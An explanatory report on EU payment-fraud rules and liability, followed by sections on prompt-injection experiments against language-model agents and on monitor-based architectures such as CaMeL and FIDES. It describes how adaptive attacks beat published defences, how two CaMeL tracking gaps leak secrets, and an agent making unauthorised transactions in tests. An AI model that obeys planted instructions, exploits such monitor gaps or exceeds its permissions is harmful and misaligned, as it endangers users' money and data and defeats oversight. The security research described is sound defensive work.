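EU law normally requires SCA when someone makes an electronic payment. Article 18 lets a bank or other payment company skip it for a remote payment that its model considers low-risk. The bank must not have found any of six warning signs: abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known pattern of fraud, an abnormal location of the payer, or a high-risk location of the payee. The payment must also be below a maximum amount, which depends on the bank's own fraud rate. The Annex to the Regulation sets these limits for cards, and stricter ones for credit transfers:

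| Largest card payment without SCA | Highest permitted fraud rate | Expected loss on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The last column multiplies the amount by the rate. For example, if 0.06% of €250 payments are fraudulent and the whole amount is lost each time, the average loss per payment is €250 × 0.0006, or 15 cents. The limits keep this figure small by requiring a much lower fraud rate for larger payments. A bank that wants to raise its maximum from €250 to €500 must reduce its fraud rate to a sixth.

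Article 19 of the Regulation defines the fraud rate, which the bank calculates over a rolling period of 90 days:

$$\text{fraud rate} = \frac{\text{value of fraudulent remote payments}}{\text{value of all remote payments of the same type}}$$

A fraud counts even if the bank later recovers the money. Both totals include payments with and without SCA, so the fraud rate among those without it can be much higher than the limit. Suppose a bank handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter. It skips SCA for €200 million of them, of which 0.2% is fraudulent, and requires it for the other €800 million, of which 0.02% is fraudulent. The total fraud is €560,000, or 0.056%. This is below the limit of 0.06%, so the bank may use its scores for payments of up to €250, even though the fraud rate among the payments without SCA is more than three times the limit.

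Under Article 20, a bank whose fraud rate exceeds the limit must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the bank must stop skipping SCA for payments in that range until its rate has been at or below the limit for a quarter. A bank could therefore have about six months of excessive fraud before it loses the permission, and an adaptive attacker can do a lot of damage in that time. However, the bank has its own reason to act sooner, because it is liable for any unauthorised payment that results from skipping SCA.

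The fraud rate is also an average, so a thief who learns which payments the model accepts as normal can get stolen cards accepted far more often than the average suggests. Article 18 limits each payment to €500 but doesn't limit a series of payments. A separate exemption for small payments does limit their number or total value. Under Article 18, a thief could make ten payments of €499 with one stolen card, unless the model detected the pattern or the card reached its own limit.

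This arrangement fails the middle version of the claim, because a probabilistic score decides whether anyone checks the payer's identity. Regulators accept this because they can measure the losses in money and make the bank cover them. They could not do the same for an assistant that leaks private emails, since nobody would know how many leaks had gone unnoticed or how to value the harm from each.

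### Fraud rates in 2024

Fraudulent payments in the EEA came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the EBA and ECB. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The rate and the average size of a fraud varied greatly between types of payment:

| Type of payment | Fraud as a share of value | Average fraud | Users' share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.033% | €76 | 38% |
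| Credit transfer | 0.001% | €2,155 | about 85% |
| Direct debit | 0.001% | €1,516 | 53% |
| Cash withdrawal | 0.010% | €363 | 53% |
| E-money (such as a prepaid balance) | 0.018% | €105 | 26% |

Credit transfers had a far lower fraud rate than cards, but thieves stole €2.5 billion through them, compared with €1.3 billion through cards. The rate is low because companies use credit transfers for very large sums, and the average transfer was €5,370. A household's risk may be quite different from the overall rate, and the published rates do not separate households from companies.

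Thieves also use cards and credit transfers differently. In more than 90% of card fraud by value, the thief made the payment directly, often with stolen card details. In 74% of credit transfer fraud by value, up from 65% a year earlier, the thief manipulated the payer into sending the money. SCA can do little about this because the real account holder passes the identity check. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers can try thousands of small payments, but transfer fraud usually takes time to deceive each victim, so transfer frauds are fewer and larger.

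Among remote card payments where banks used a risk score to skip SCA, fraud was about 0.09% of the value in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, so the payments that banks chose as low-risk had about the average fraud rate. The published totals fit two explanations. The scores may have found payments that would have had much less fraud than average with SCA, and skipping it raised their fraud rate to about the average. Or the scores may be poor at finding safe payments, and SCA may make only a small difference.

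The rate of 0.08% to 0.09% is also higher than the Annex allows for payments above €100. The limits apply to each bank's overall rate, not to the rate for payments that skip SCA, so this does not show that banks broke the rules. But a bank whose overall rate matched the average of 0.091% could skip SCA only for card payments of up to €100.

Risk scores compared well with some other reasons for skipping SCA. Fraud rates were 0.10% to 0.11% for remote card payments exempt because of their small value, and 0.12% to 0.15% for charges that a merchant made under an earlier agreement. The results were worse for e-money, where remote payments that skipped SCA because of a risk score had a fraud rate of 0.142%, about eight times the rate for e-money as a whole.

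### Why these comparisons are not experiments

Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where SCA may not be compulsory, payments without SCA had three times as much fraud by value and four times as much by number. The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that SCA works. But for credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with SCA than without it.

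The explanation offered for the credit transfer result is the kinds of payment involved. Banks tend to use strong customer authentication (SCA) for larger or riskier transfers, which also attract thieves. They often skip it for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for payments through secure corporate systems, where fraud is rare. This explanation is convincing, but the same kind of selection affects the comparison for cards.

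Some of this selection makes SCA look less effective than it is by narrowing the gap in fraud rates between payments with and without it. If a bank's scores work at all, the riskier remote payments go through SCA and the safer ones skip it. Most card payments without SCA are contactless purchases in shops, and the fraud rate for in-person card payments is only 0.007%.

Other differences make SCA look more effective than it is. The payments without it include merchant-initiated charges and a large group that banks reported as outside the rules, with fraud rates of up to 0.18%. Those payments may attract fraud for reasons other than the missing check, such as the kind of merchant involved. Thieves also choose which payments to attack. If every card payment required SCA, some thieves would give up, but others would start deceiving cardholders, as they already do with credit transfers. Doubling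 the use of SCA would therefore prevent less fraud than the comparison suggests.

A bank could run an experiment to measure how much fraud strong customer authentication (SCA) prevents at each level of risk. It could take payments with similar fraud scores, choose at random which ones need SCA, and count the frauds in each group. This would not cost much with payments of €20 or €30. However, thieves might still change their methods once the bank applied the results to everyone.

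### Getting the money back

People often call bank payments reversible, which can mean either that the bank recovers the money from the thief or that it refunds the customer from its own funds. Only recovery eliminates the loss, because a refund shifts it to the bank while the thief still has the money.

European banks seem to have recovered only about a tenth of the money stolen through fraudulent payments in 2024. They reported total losses of €3.77 billion, compared with €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same frauds because a bank may record a loss months after the fraud. Losses grew by 23% and fraud by 17%, which the EBA and ECB read as a sign that banks had become less successful at recovering stolen money.

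The right to a refund depends on the type of payment. For most direct debits, the payer can get the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. A credit transfer is much harder to undo, because the customer generally cannot cancel it once the bank has received the order. Instant transfers leave even less time to stop a payment. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in the euro-area countries with complete data grew by 98%, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%. But the average fraudulent instant transfer was smaller, at about €1,330 in the second half of 2024, compared with about €3,010 for fraudulent ordinary transfers.

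These differences matter more than the fraud rates to a builder giving an AI assistant a payment tool. The user has eight weeks to notice a mistake the assistant makes with a direct debit, but after a mistaken instant transfer the money may be gone before the user reads the notification.

### Who bears the loss

Users bore €2.49 billion of the losses in 2024, or about two thirds. Their own banks and payment companies bore €829 million, and others, such as the bank on the other side of the payment, bore €454 million. Users bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfers.

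The main reason is that the law treats authorised and unauthorised payments differently. Under current EU law, a bank generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If a thief persuades the customer to make the payment, many banks treat it as authorised, and the customer bears the loss. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks treat every payment that passed SCA as authorised. If so, SCA protects customers against some frauds but makes them more likely to bear the losses from frauds it doesn't stop.

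The division of losses also varies by country. For card fraud, payment companies in Ireland bore more than 80% of the losses, while users in Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia often bore more than 70%. For credit transfers, users bore more than 80% in most countries, but only about 59% in Austria. National practice, how courts interpret "gross negligence" and how banks report losses may all contribute to these differences, which are probably too large to be explained by how persuasive fraudsters are in each country.

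A low fraud rate can therefore coexist with an unfair division of the losses. At a rate of 0.001%, banks could refund every victim of credit-transfer fraud by charging all customers about one cent per €1,000 sent, plus administration. Currently, most customers pay nothing and a few lose an average of about €2,000. A bank that doesn't pay for most of these losses also has less reason to improve its model.

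Full refunds could lead some customers to invent frauds, so a bank would need a way to investigate claims. The objection that refunds would make customers careless is less convincing, because training did so little in the phishing trials that making people more careful may not prevent much fraud. A bank sees far more frauds than any customer does, and it can improve its model, delay a suspicious transfer or warn the customer.

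### The new EU rules on liability

In early December 2026, the EU was close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation that would change how losses are divided. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules would apply 21 months after the Regulation enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so customers will have to wait until at least the autumn of 2028.

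The biggest change concerns thieves who pretend to be the customer's bank. Under Article 59 of the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU, the bank must refund the full amount if the thief used a channel that appeared to belong to the bank, such as its phone number. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal. It may refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. It must prove this and invite the customer to explain what happened before deciding.

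This rule does not cover fraud by a thief who pretends to be a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. The distinction makes some sense as an incentive, because a bank can do more to stop people from imitating its own phone number than to stop them from imitating someone's daughter. It makes less sense as a way to decide who deserves compensation, since the victims of both kinds of fraud may be equally blameless.

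Article 65 would give a bank's suspicions legal consequences for a much wider range of frauds. If a bank has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" that a payment is fraudulent, it must suspend the payment. If it does not, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. A payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual.

The text does not define how high a risk score must be to give a bank such reasons, and the base-rate calculation shows why this will be hard to settle. If every alert counted, banks using the example model would have to suspend about 1,000 genuine credit transfers for every 18 frauds it caught. If fraud had to be more likely than not, banks could let most flagged transfers through, and customers would still pay for many of the frauds among them. Courts will probably have to decide the threshold. The model's score will matter even more for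 instant transfers, because the bank does not have to ask the customer about a suspicious payment and may have to rely on the information it already has.

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes a rule that a bank without appropriate safeguards against fraud must cover its customers' losses. The rule is meant to stop banks from avoiding liability by not looking for fraud, which would leave them with no suspicions to act on. Online platforms that are told about fraudulent content and fail to remove it will also have to repay banks for refunds.

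The agreed text also makes the party that relies on a risk score bear the loss when the score is wrong. If either the payer's or the merchant's bank skips SCA under an exemption, the payer does not bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. If the merchant's bank applied the exemption, it must compensate the payer's bank. When a customer denies authorising a payment, the fact that it passed SCA will not necessarily be enough to prove otherwise.

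Customers would lose one protection, though. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman in Poland who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700 from her account. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026, the Court ruled that under current law a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it suspects gross negligence. The only exception is when the bank suspects the customer of fraud. The bank can claim the money back afterwards if it proves the customer was grossly negligent.

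Article 56 of the new text would allow a bank to withhold the refund if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence. It could then investigate for up to 15 business days, and if it still refused, the customer would have to challenge the decision. The Court of Justice objected to putting this burden on the customer when it interpreted the current law. The bank would still have to produce evidence of the negligence, but the customer would be without the €700 in the meantime.

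Customers will also be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period, which the bank may not change on its own. A thief may try to talk the customer into raising this limit, so an increase made through an app or by phone will take effect only after a delay, four hours by default, according to The Portugal Brief. The customer can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. Four hours may be long enough for a victim to speak to someone else and realise what is happening, although a patient thief can call back later.

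## Attack experiments on language-model agents

Because leaks from a language-model agent can go unnoticed, much of the evidence on how often attacks on agents succeed comes from experiments.

### How an experiment works

The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as rescheduling a meeting, and the tools to do it. The tester also picks a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a file, and plants text in something the agent will read to try to achieve that goal. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, which OpenAI had filled with requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, complied with these requests in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, complied in none.

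A program can easily check whether an attack has deleted a file. When success is harder to define, testers often ask another language model to judge it, but the attack may fool that model too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

The result also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what they learn from each failure. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of texts, usually ones that worked on older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker repeatedly revises the most promising texts based on how the system responds.

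Nasr and colleagues automated this process in several ways. One method uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes of wording would help, but it is still unreliable for text. Another trains an attacking model by scoring each attempt. In a third, a language model rewrites the best texts found so far and a second model grades the results. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, then revise the text and try again.

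### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to help with something its developer forbids. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

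| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
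| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate filter around the model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate filter around the model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

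Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in roughly the way its inventors had, and those tests differed, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Each rate is the share of cases in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, not the share of all attempted texts that worked.

After the agent has done its task, the MELON defence runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the second run attempts one of the same actions, the untrusted text probably prompted that action, not the user. The automated search had no information about MELON but beat it in 76% of cases by coming across texts that worked only in the first run. When given information about how MELON worked, the attacking model quickly learned to write texts that triggered no malicious action when the task was to summarise.

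Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the word is missing from the output, the second model presumably followed the text instead. The successful attacks redefined the user's task so mildly that the second model still repeated the word.

People did even better than the automated attacks. Contestants beat all 40 of the contest's challenges, which covered several defences and models. In a direct comparison on a subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants, taken together, in 100%.

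### Why fixed tests had made the defences look strong

When MetaSecAlign was tested against a fixed set of known attacks, 2% of them succeeded. In some similar tests of Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only 1% did. Developers often use the same kinds of attack to build a defence, for example as training data, so a good score may mean only that the defence recognises those attacks. OpenSSL's advertised error rate for its prime test was misleading in the same way.

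Some of the difference may come from the number of tries. The attacking model that learned from its scores had 160 tries on each case, in 32 sessions of five. If 160 different texts each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 80% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. A fixed test that runs a few texts once would miss this. The jump from 1% to more than 95% therefore does not measure the effect of adapting alone, although it hardly matters to a user of these defences whether an attack succeeded because the attacker adapted or because it made many tries.

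The filters failed for another reason. Many of the texts that got past them looked like ordinary office messages, such as a note about a new company policy. A filter that blocked these would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. This is evidence against the weak version of the claim, under which such a combination would be acceptable. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unskilled attackers.

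A casual attacker would do worse than the results in the table, because the experiments gave the automated search extra help. When it attacked a filter, for instance, it received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would not normally see. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Security engineers usually make such assumptions, since designs leak and computing gets cheaper. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break in a day is much weaker than a 128-bit key. Contestants had less information than the automated search, but they still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

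### Results for current models

Some of the models behind these defences, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. Companies publish results for newer ones in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to attack other models. When attacks were hidden in material that the agent reads, 0.21% succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the user directly tried to override the developer's instructions, 0.01% of attacks succeeded against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks against Sol, so hidden attacks succeeded more often than direct ones against both models.

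These gains may last longer than those of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but training against an attacker that kept searching for new ones gave some. OpenAI trains its models the second way, with GPT-Red as the attacker. However, this training protects mainly against the kinds of attack the training attacker can find, so tests with GPT-Red may overstate how secure these models are.

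Astra did less well in an outside test. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt-injection contests, tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in 2026. The test covered coding, software tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. If each attempt independently had the 0.21% chance of success found in OpenAI's own test, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. The gap is not surprising, because Gray Swan picked the attacks. But the attacks were written before Astra's release, and an attacker who could adapt them to Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

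Anthropic also reports low attack success rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which it controlled a web browser. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. But Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

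Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result but not proof of immunity. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them about 7% of the time.

Results from February 2026 show how much an attack's success depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by the blogger manveerc, gives figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 taken from Anthropic's system card of 17 February.

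| Model | Setting | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Coding | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, all safeguards | 1 | 8% |
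| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, all safeguards | Unlimited | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, mixed | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, mixed | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, mixed | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, mixed | 15 | 8.5% |

The trend within each company is clearly downward. But the table doesn't show which company's models are safer, because Gray Swan's set of attacks changes between contests and the companies may have tested with different safeguards enabled.

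### Are the tries independent?

The February figures include success rates for one try and for unlimited tries, which allows a comparison with the formula for retries. If every try against Sonnet 4.6 had the same independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds after eight tries and would be almost certain to succeed within a hundred. With unlimited tries, however, the attackers succeeded only half the time.

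The results for Opus 4.6 depart from the formula even more clearly. With a 17.8% chance of success per try, an attacker should have a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 tries, and the chance of failing 200 times in a row should be about one in $10^{17}$. But 21.4% of attacks had still not succeeded after 200 tries.

The simplest explanation is that scenarios differ. An agent may reliably ignore a strange request to email a password but easily fall for a request that resembles the next step of its task. Suppose a share $v$ of scenarios is vulnerable, each try in those scenarios succeeds independently with probability $q$, and the rest resist everything. The average success rate after $n$ tries is then

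$$v\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)$$

For Sonnet 4.6, $v$ would be 50%. A single try succeeds 8% of the time on average, so $q$ must be 16%.

| Tries | Every scenario has an 8% chance | Half have a 16% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 28% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 41% |
| 20 | 81% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 50% |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first few tries. A tester who stopped at four could not tell whether the rate would approach 50% or 100%, which is a good reason to publish results for many tries.

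The real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly into two groups. Attacks probably succeed on the first try in some scenarios and only after hundreds in others, in which case the average success rate would keep rising slowly with more tries. The published pairs of figures rule out every try having the same, independent chance of success, but they fit many other patterns.

A plateau in an automated test may reflect the limits of the attacker as much as the strength of the model. An automated attacker that keeps producing variations on one idea will fail repeatedly against a model that recognises the idea, and the scenario will look resistant even though a different idea would work. Nasr and colleagues found something like this when they compared their automated search with human contestants. The search failed in 31% of cases, and the contestants succeeded in all of those. To separate the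 two explanations, a tester would have to publish the results for each scenario and try several different attackers on those that resisted the first.

Adding safeguards to Opus 4.6, without changing the model, raised the share of scenarios that withstood 200 attack attempts from 21.4% to 42.9%. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios.

### What a plateau does to the 99% argument

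Willison's argument that "99% is a failing grade" assumes that an attacker will find the remaining 1%. How the attacker finds it depends on how the failures are distributed. Two agents could each resist 99% of attacks across 100 kinds of task in different ways. One might have a 1% chance of failing on every attempt, whatever the task, while the other always resists on 99 kinds of task and always fails on the remaining one.

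An attacker can eventually succeed against the first agent by repeating an attack. With 69 tries, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding on any task, so the owner could gain a lot by limiting the number of tries. Repeating an attack on the second agent is pointless, because on a given task it works on the first try or never, so the attacker has to find the weak task. Limiting tries would not help, because users whose agents perform that task would still be exposed and other users would already be safe.

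The second pattern is better for a careful owner, who can look for the weak task and remove it from the agent's duties. If an assistant resists attacks when it summarises mail but not when it fills in web forms, the owner can stop it from filling in forms. In the first pattern, there is no particular task to remove. But the owner has to find every weak task before an attacker does, and a task that resisted all the known attacks may still fail against a new one.

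The average of 1% is almost useless to a company that runs thousands of copies of one agent on the same task, because the company's own rate could be close to 0% or close to 100%.

The argument therefore still holds for an attacker who can choose among many targets or tasks, who will find the 1% under either pattern, but an attacker who needs a particular agent to do a particular thing may fail however often they try. To know which situation it is in, a company has to test its own agent on its own tasks, because an average over somebody else's scenarios can overstate or understate its risk.

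### From success rates to risk

Manveerc calculates that if an agent handles 50 tasks a day involving untrusted content, and attacks succeed in 8% of them, it would be compromised about four times a day, or roughly 80 times a month. This is correct only if every task contains a skilled attack. Testers include one in each task, but most of the emails and web pages an agent reads in real use come from people who aren't trying to attack it. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack, the same agent would be compromised about once every seven years. These experiments can't show the true proportion, which will probably rise if attacks prove profitable. TechRepublic likewise notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the chance of a breach in real use.

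The success rates in these experiments also don't measure how much harm an attack would do, because very different events each count as one success. In the StruQ test, the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, while in some of Gray Swan's scenarios, success meant stealing data or moving money.

Agents can also cause harm without being attacked. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces where the difficulty came from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even when given a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the model made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests of that kind. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. A filter for malicious text would not prevent such transactions, because no attacker is involved.

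Future attacks are the largest unknown. Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, and that failed attempts to break it are only as informative as the effort behind them. In the coding results, for example, Manveerc attributes Sonnet 4.6's rate of 0% to the structured text that coding agents read, which supposedly makes attacks easy to detect, and 200 failed attacks on Opus 4.6 seemed to support this. But in June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported that adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 2.09% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5. The attackers had probably improved, though it is also possible that Opus 4.8 was easier to fool than Opus 4.6.

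## Experiments with architectures that enclose an untrusted model

Attack experiments measure how often a model obeys text planted by an attacker. Some researchers assume it sometimes will, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. In their designs, the model proposes an action, a reference monitor decides whether the rules allow it, and an ordinary program carries it out. Experiments on these systems can measure how many attacks still do harm and how much useful work the rules prevent.

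### A gate with a fixed list of actions

Bhattarai and Vu call their version a Command Gate. The builder lists every type of action the agent may request, such as reading a document or sending an email, and the parameters each one needs. The model can only fill in requests from this list. A function $\sigma$ then takes the action $a$, its parameters and the context, which includes the user's identity and the labels on the data, and returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", a trusted program turns the request into a real call to the mail server or the bank.

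Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that $\sigma$ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action. Under these assumptions, nothing the model writes can make the system run an action that is missing from the list, or one for which

$$\sigma(a, \text{parameters}, \text{context}) = \text{deny}$$

This follows because every path from the model to a tool goes through $\sigma$. Like the bound on the Miller–Rabin test, the guarantee covers every input, but here the chance of a forbidden action is zero, so an attacker gains nothing by trying again. The guarantee also holds whether or not training can teach a model to distinguish commands from data, which was the subject of Theorem 3.3.

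Suppose a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email the user's private login key to an attacker. The model may propose that email, but the gate blocks it because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has approved its release.

The theorem does not cover harm done through actions the rules permit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that may email people inside the company without asking for approval. This rule keeps data from leaving the company, but an attacker could still make the assistant email a coworker asking them to ignore a security alert.

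Bhattarai and Vu report no experiment with their gate. They propose targets for such an experiment, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a fall of less than 10% in the share of tasks completed. In tests of two similar systems, CaMeL and FIDES, the share of tasks completed fell by much more.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It develops Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values, such as a date or an amount, but cannot use tools.

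In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before the program uses a sensitive tool, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy.

Take the user who types "pay the plumber". A thief has got into the plumber's mailbox and sent an invoice with the thief's own account number. The privileged model sees only the user's three words and the list of tools, and might write this simplified program:

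```
email   = latest_email(sender="plumber")
amount  = read_untrusted(email, "amount due")
account = read_untrusted(email, "account number")
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

If the invoice also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, the program won't forward them, because it has no line that forwards mail. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model has no tool to carry it out.

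The changed account number is more dangerous because the program already contains a payment, so the thief only needs to change a value it uses. Separating the two models does not prevent this, but the labels do if the policy for `send_money` requires the account number to come from the user or the user's list of approved payees. The interpreter checks the label, which shows that the number came from an email, and blocks the payment.

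A better program would look up the plumber's account in the list of payees and take only the amount from the email. The thief's account number would then have no effect. The thief could still raise the amount, but the extra money would go to the plumber, and a cap on payments would limit the damage.

This policy can also reject a legitimate payment. If the plumber really has changed banks, the assistant can't pay until the user updates the list. The labels can't distinguish a real change from a fraudulent one, since both account numbers arrive in an email from the plumber's address, so someone has to phone the plumber to check.

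### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues identified two ways secrets could escape CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL correctly blocks a program that sends an email only if the account balance is above some threshold, because the email would reveal something about the balance. One way around this is that a program can first set a variable called `rich` to true, then change it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that change and never marks `rich` as secret, so a later line can send an email that depends on `rich`.

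The second gap is in the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. One bit would rarely matter, but the interpreter does not track the loop, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

An attacker could use either gap only if the privileged model wrote a suitable program. That should be difficult to arrange when the model never reads the attacker's text, although a user might paste in a malicious request. Still, both gaps show that a deterministic monitor can have errors. There is no proof that CaMeL's tracking is complete, and its designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

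Garby and colleagues supply such a proof for a small programming language they designed, in which every value carries a label. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that information cannot flow untracked, except for what a program reveals by failing to finish. Programmers can override a label only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find.

### The cost of CaMeL's checks

Researchers have usually tested these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Testers pair each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and also run the user tasks without attacks to measure how useful the agent is.

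Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof ensures that the labels are right and the checks run, but it cannot ensure that the policy forbids everything an attacker might want, so successes of this kind do not contradict it.

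The comparison suggests that much of CaMeL's performance penalty comes from its particular rules and that other rules could reduce it. But the comparison covers only banking, one of the four environments, and tests of FIDES show that banking tasks are unusually hard to protect.

### Labels in FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built and tested FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can react to some of what it finds. Each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

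When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

$$\{\text{Ann, Ben, Carla}\} \cap \{\text{Ben, Carla, Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben, Carla}\}$$

FIDES enforces two basic policies, separately or together. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data to a group only if everyone in the group is permitted to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn, but it does not stop the attacker from steering the agent.

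The simplest way to apply these labels is to treat the whole conversation as untrusted once the model has read one untrusted email. The agent can then do very little for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by putting the untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

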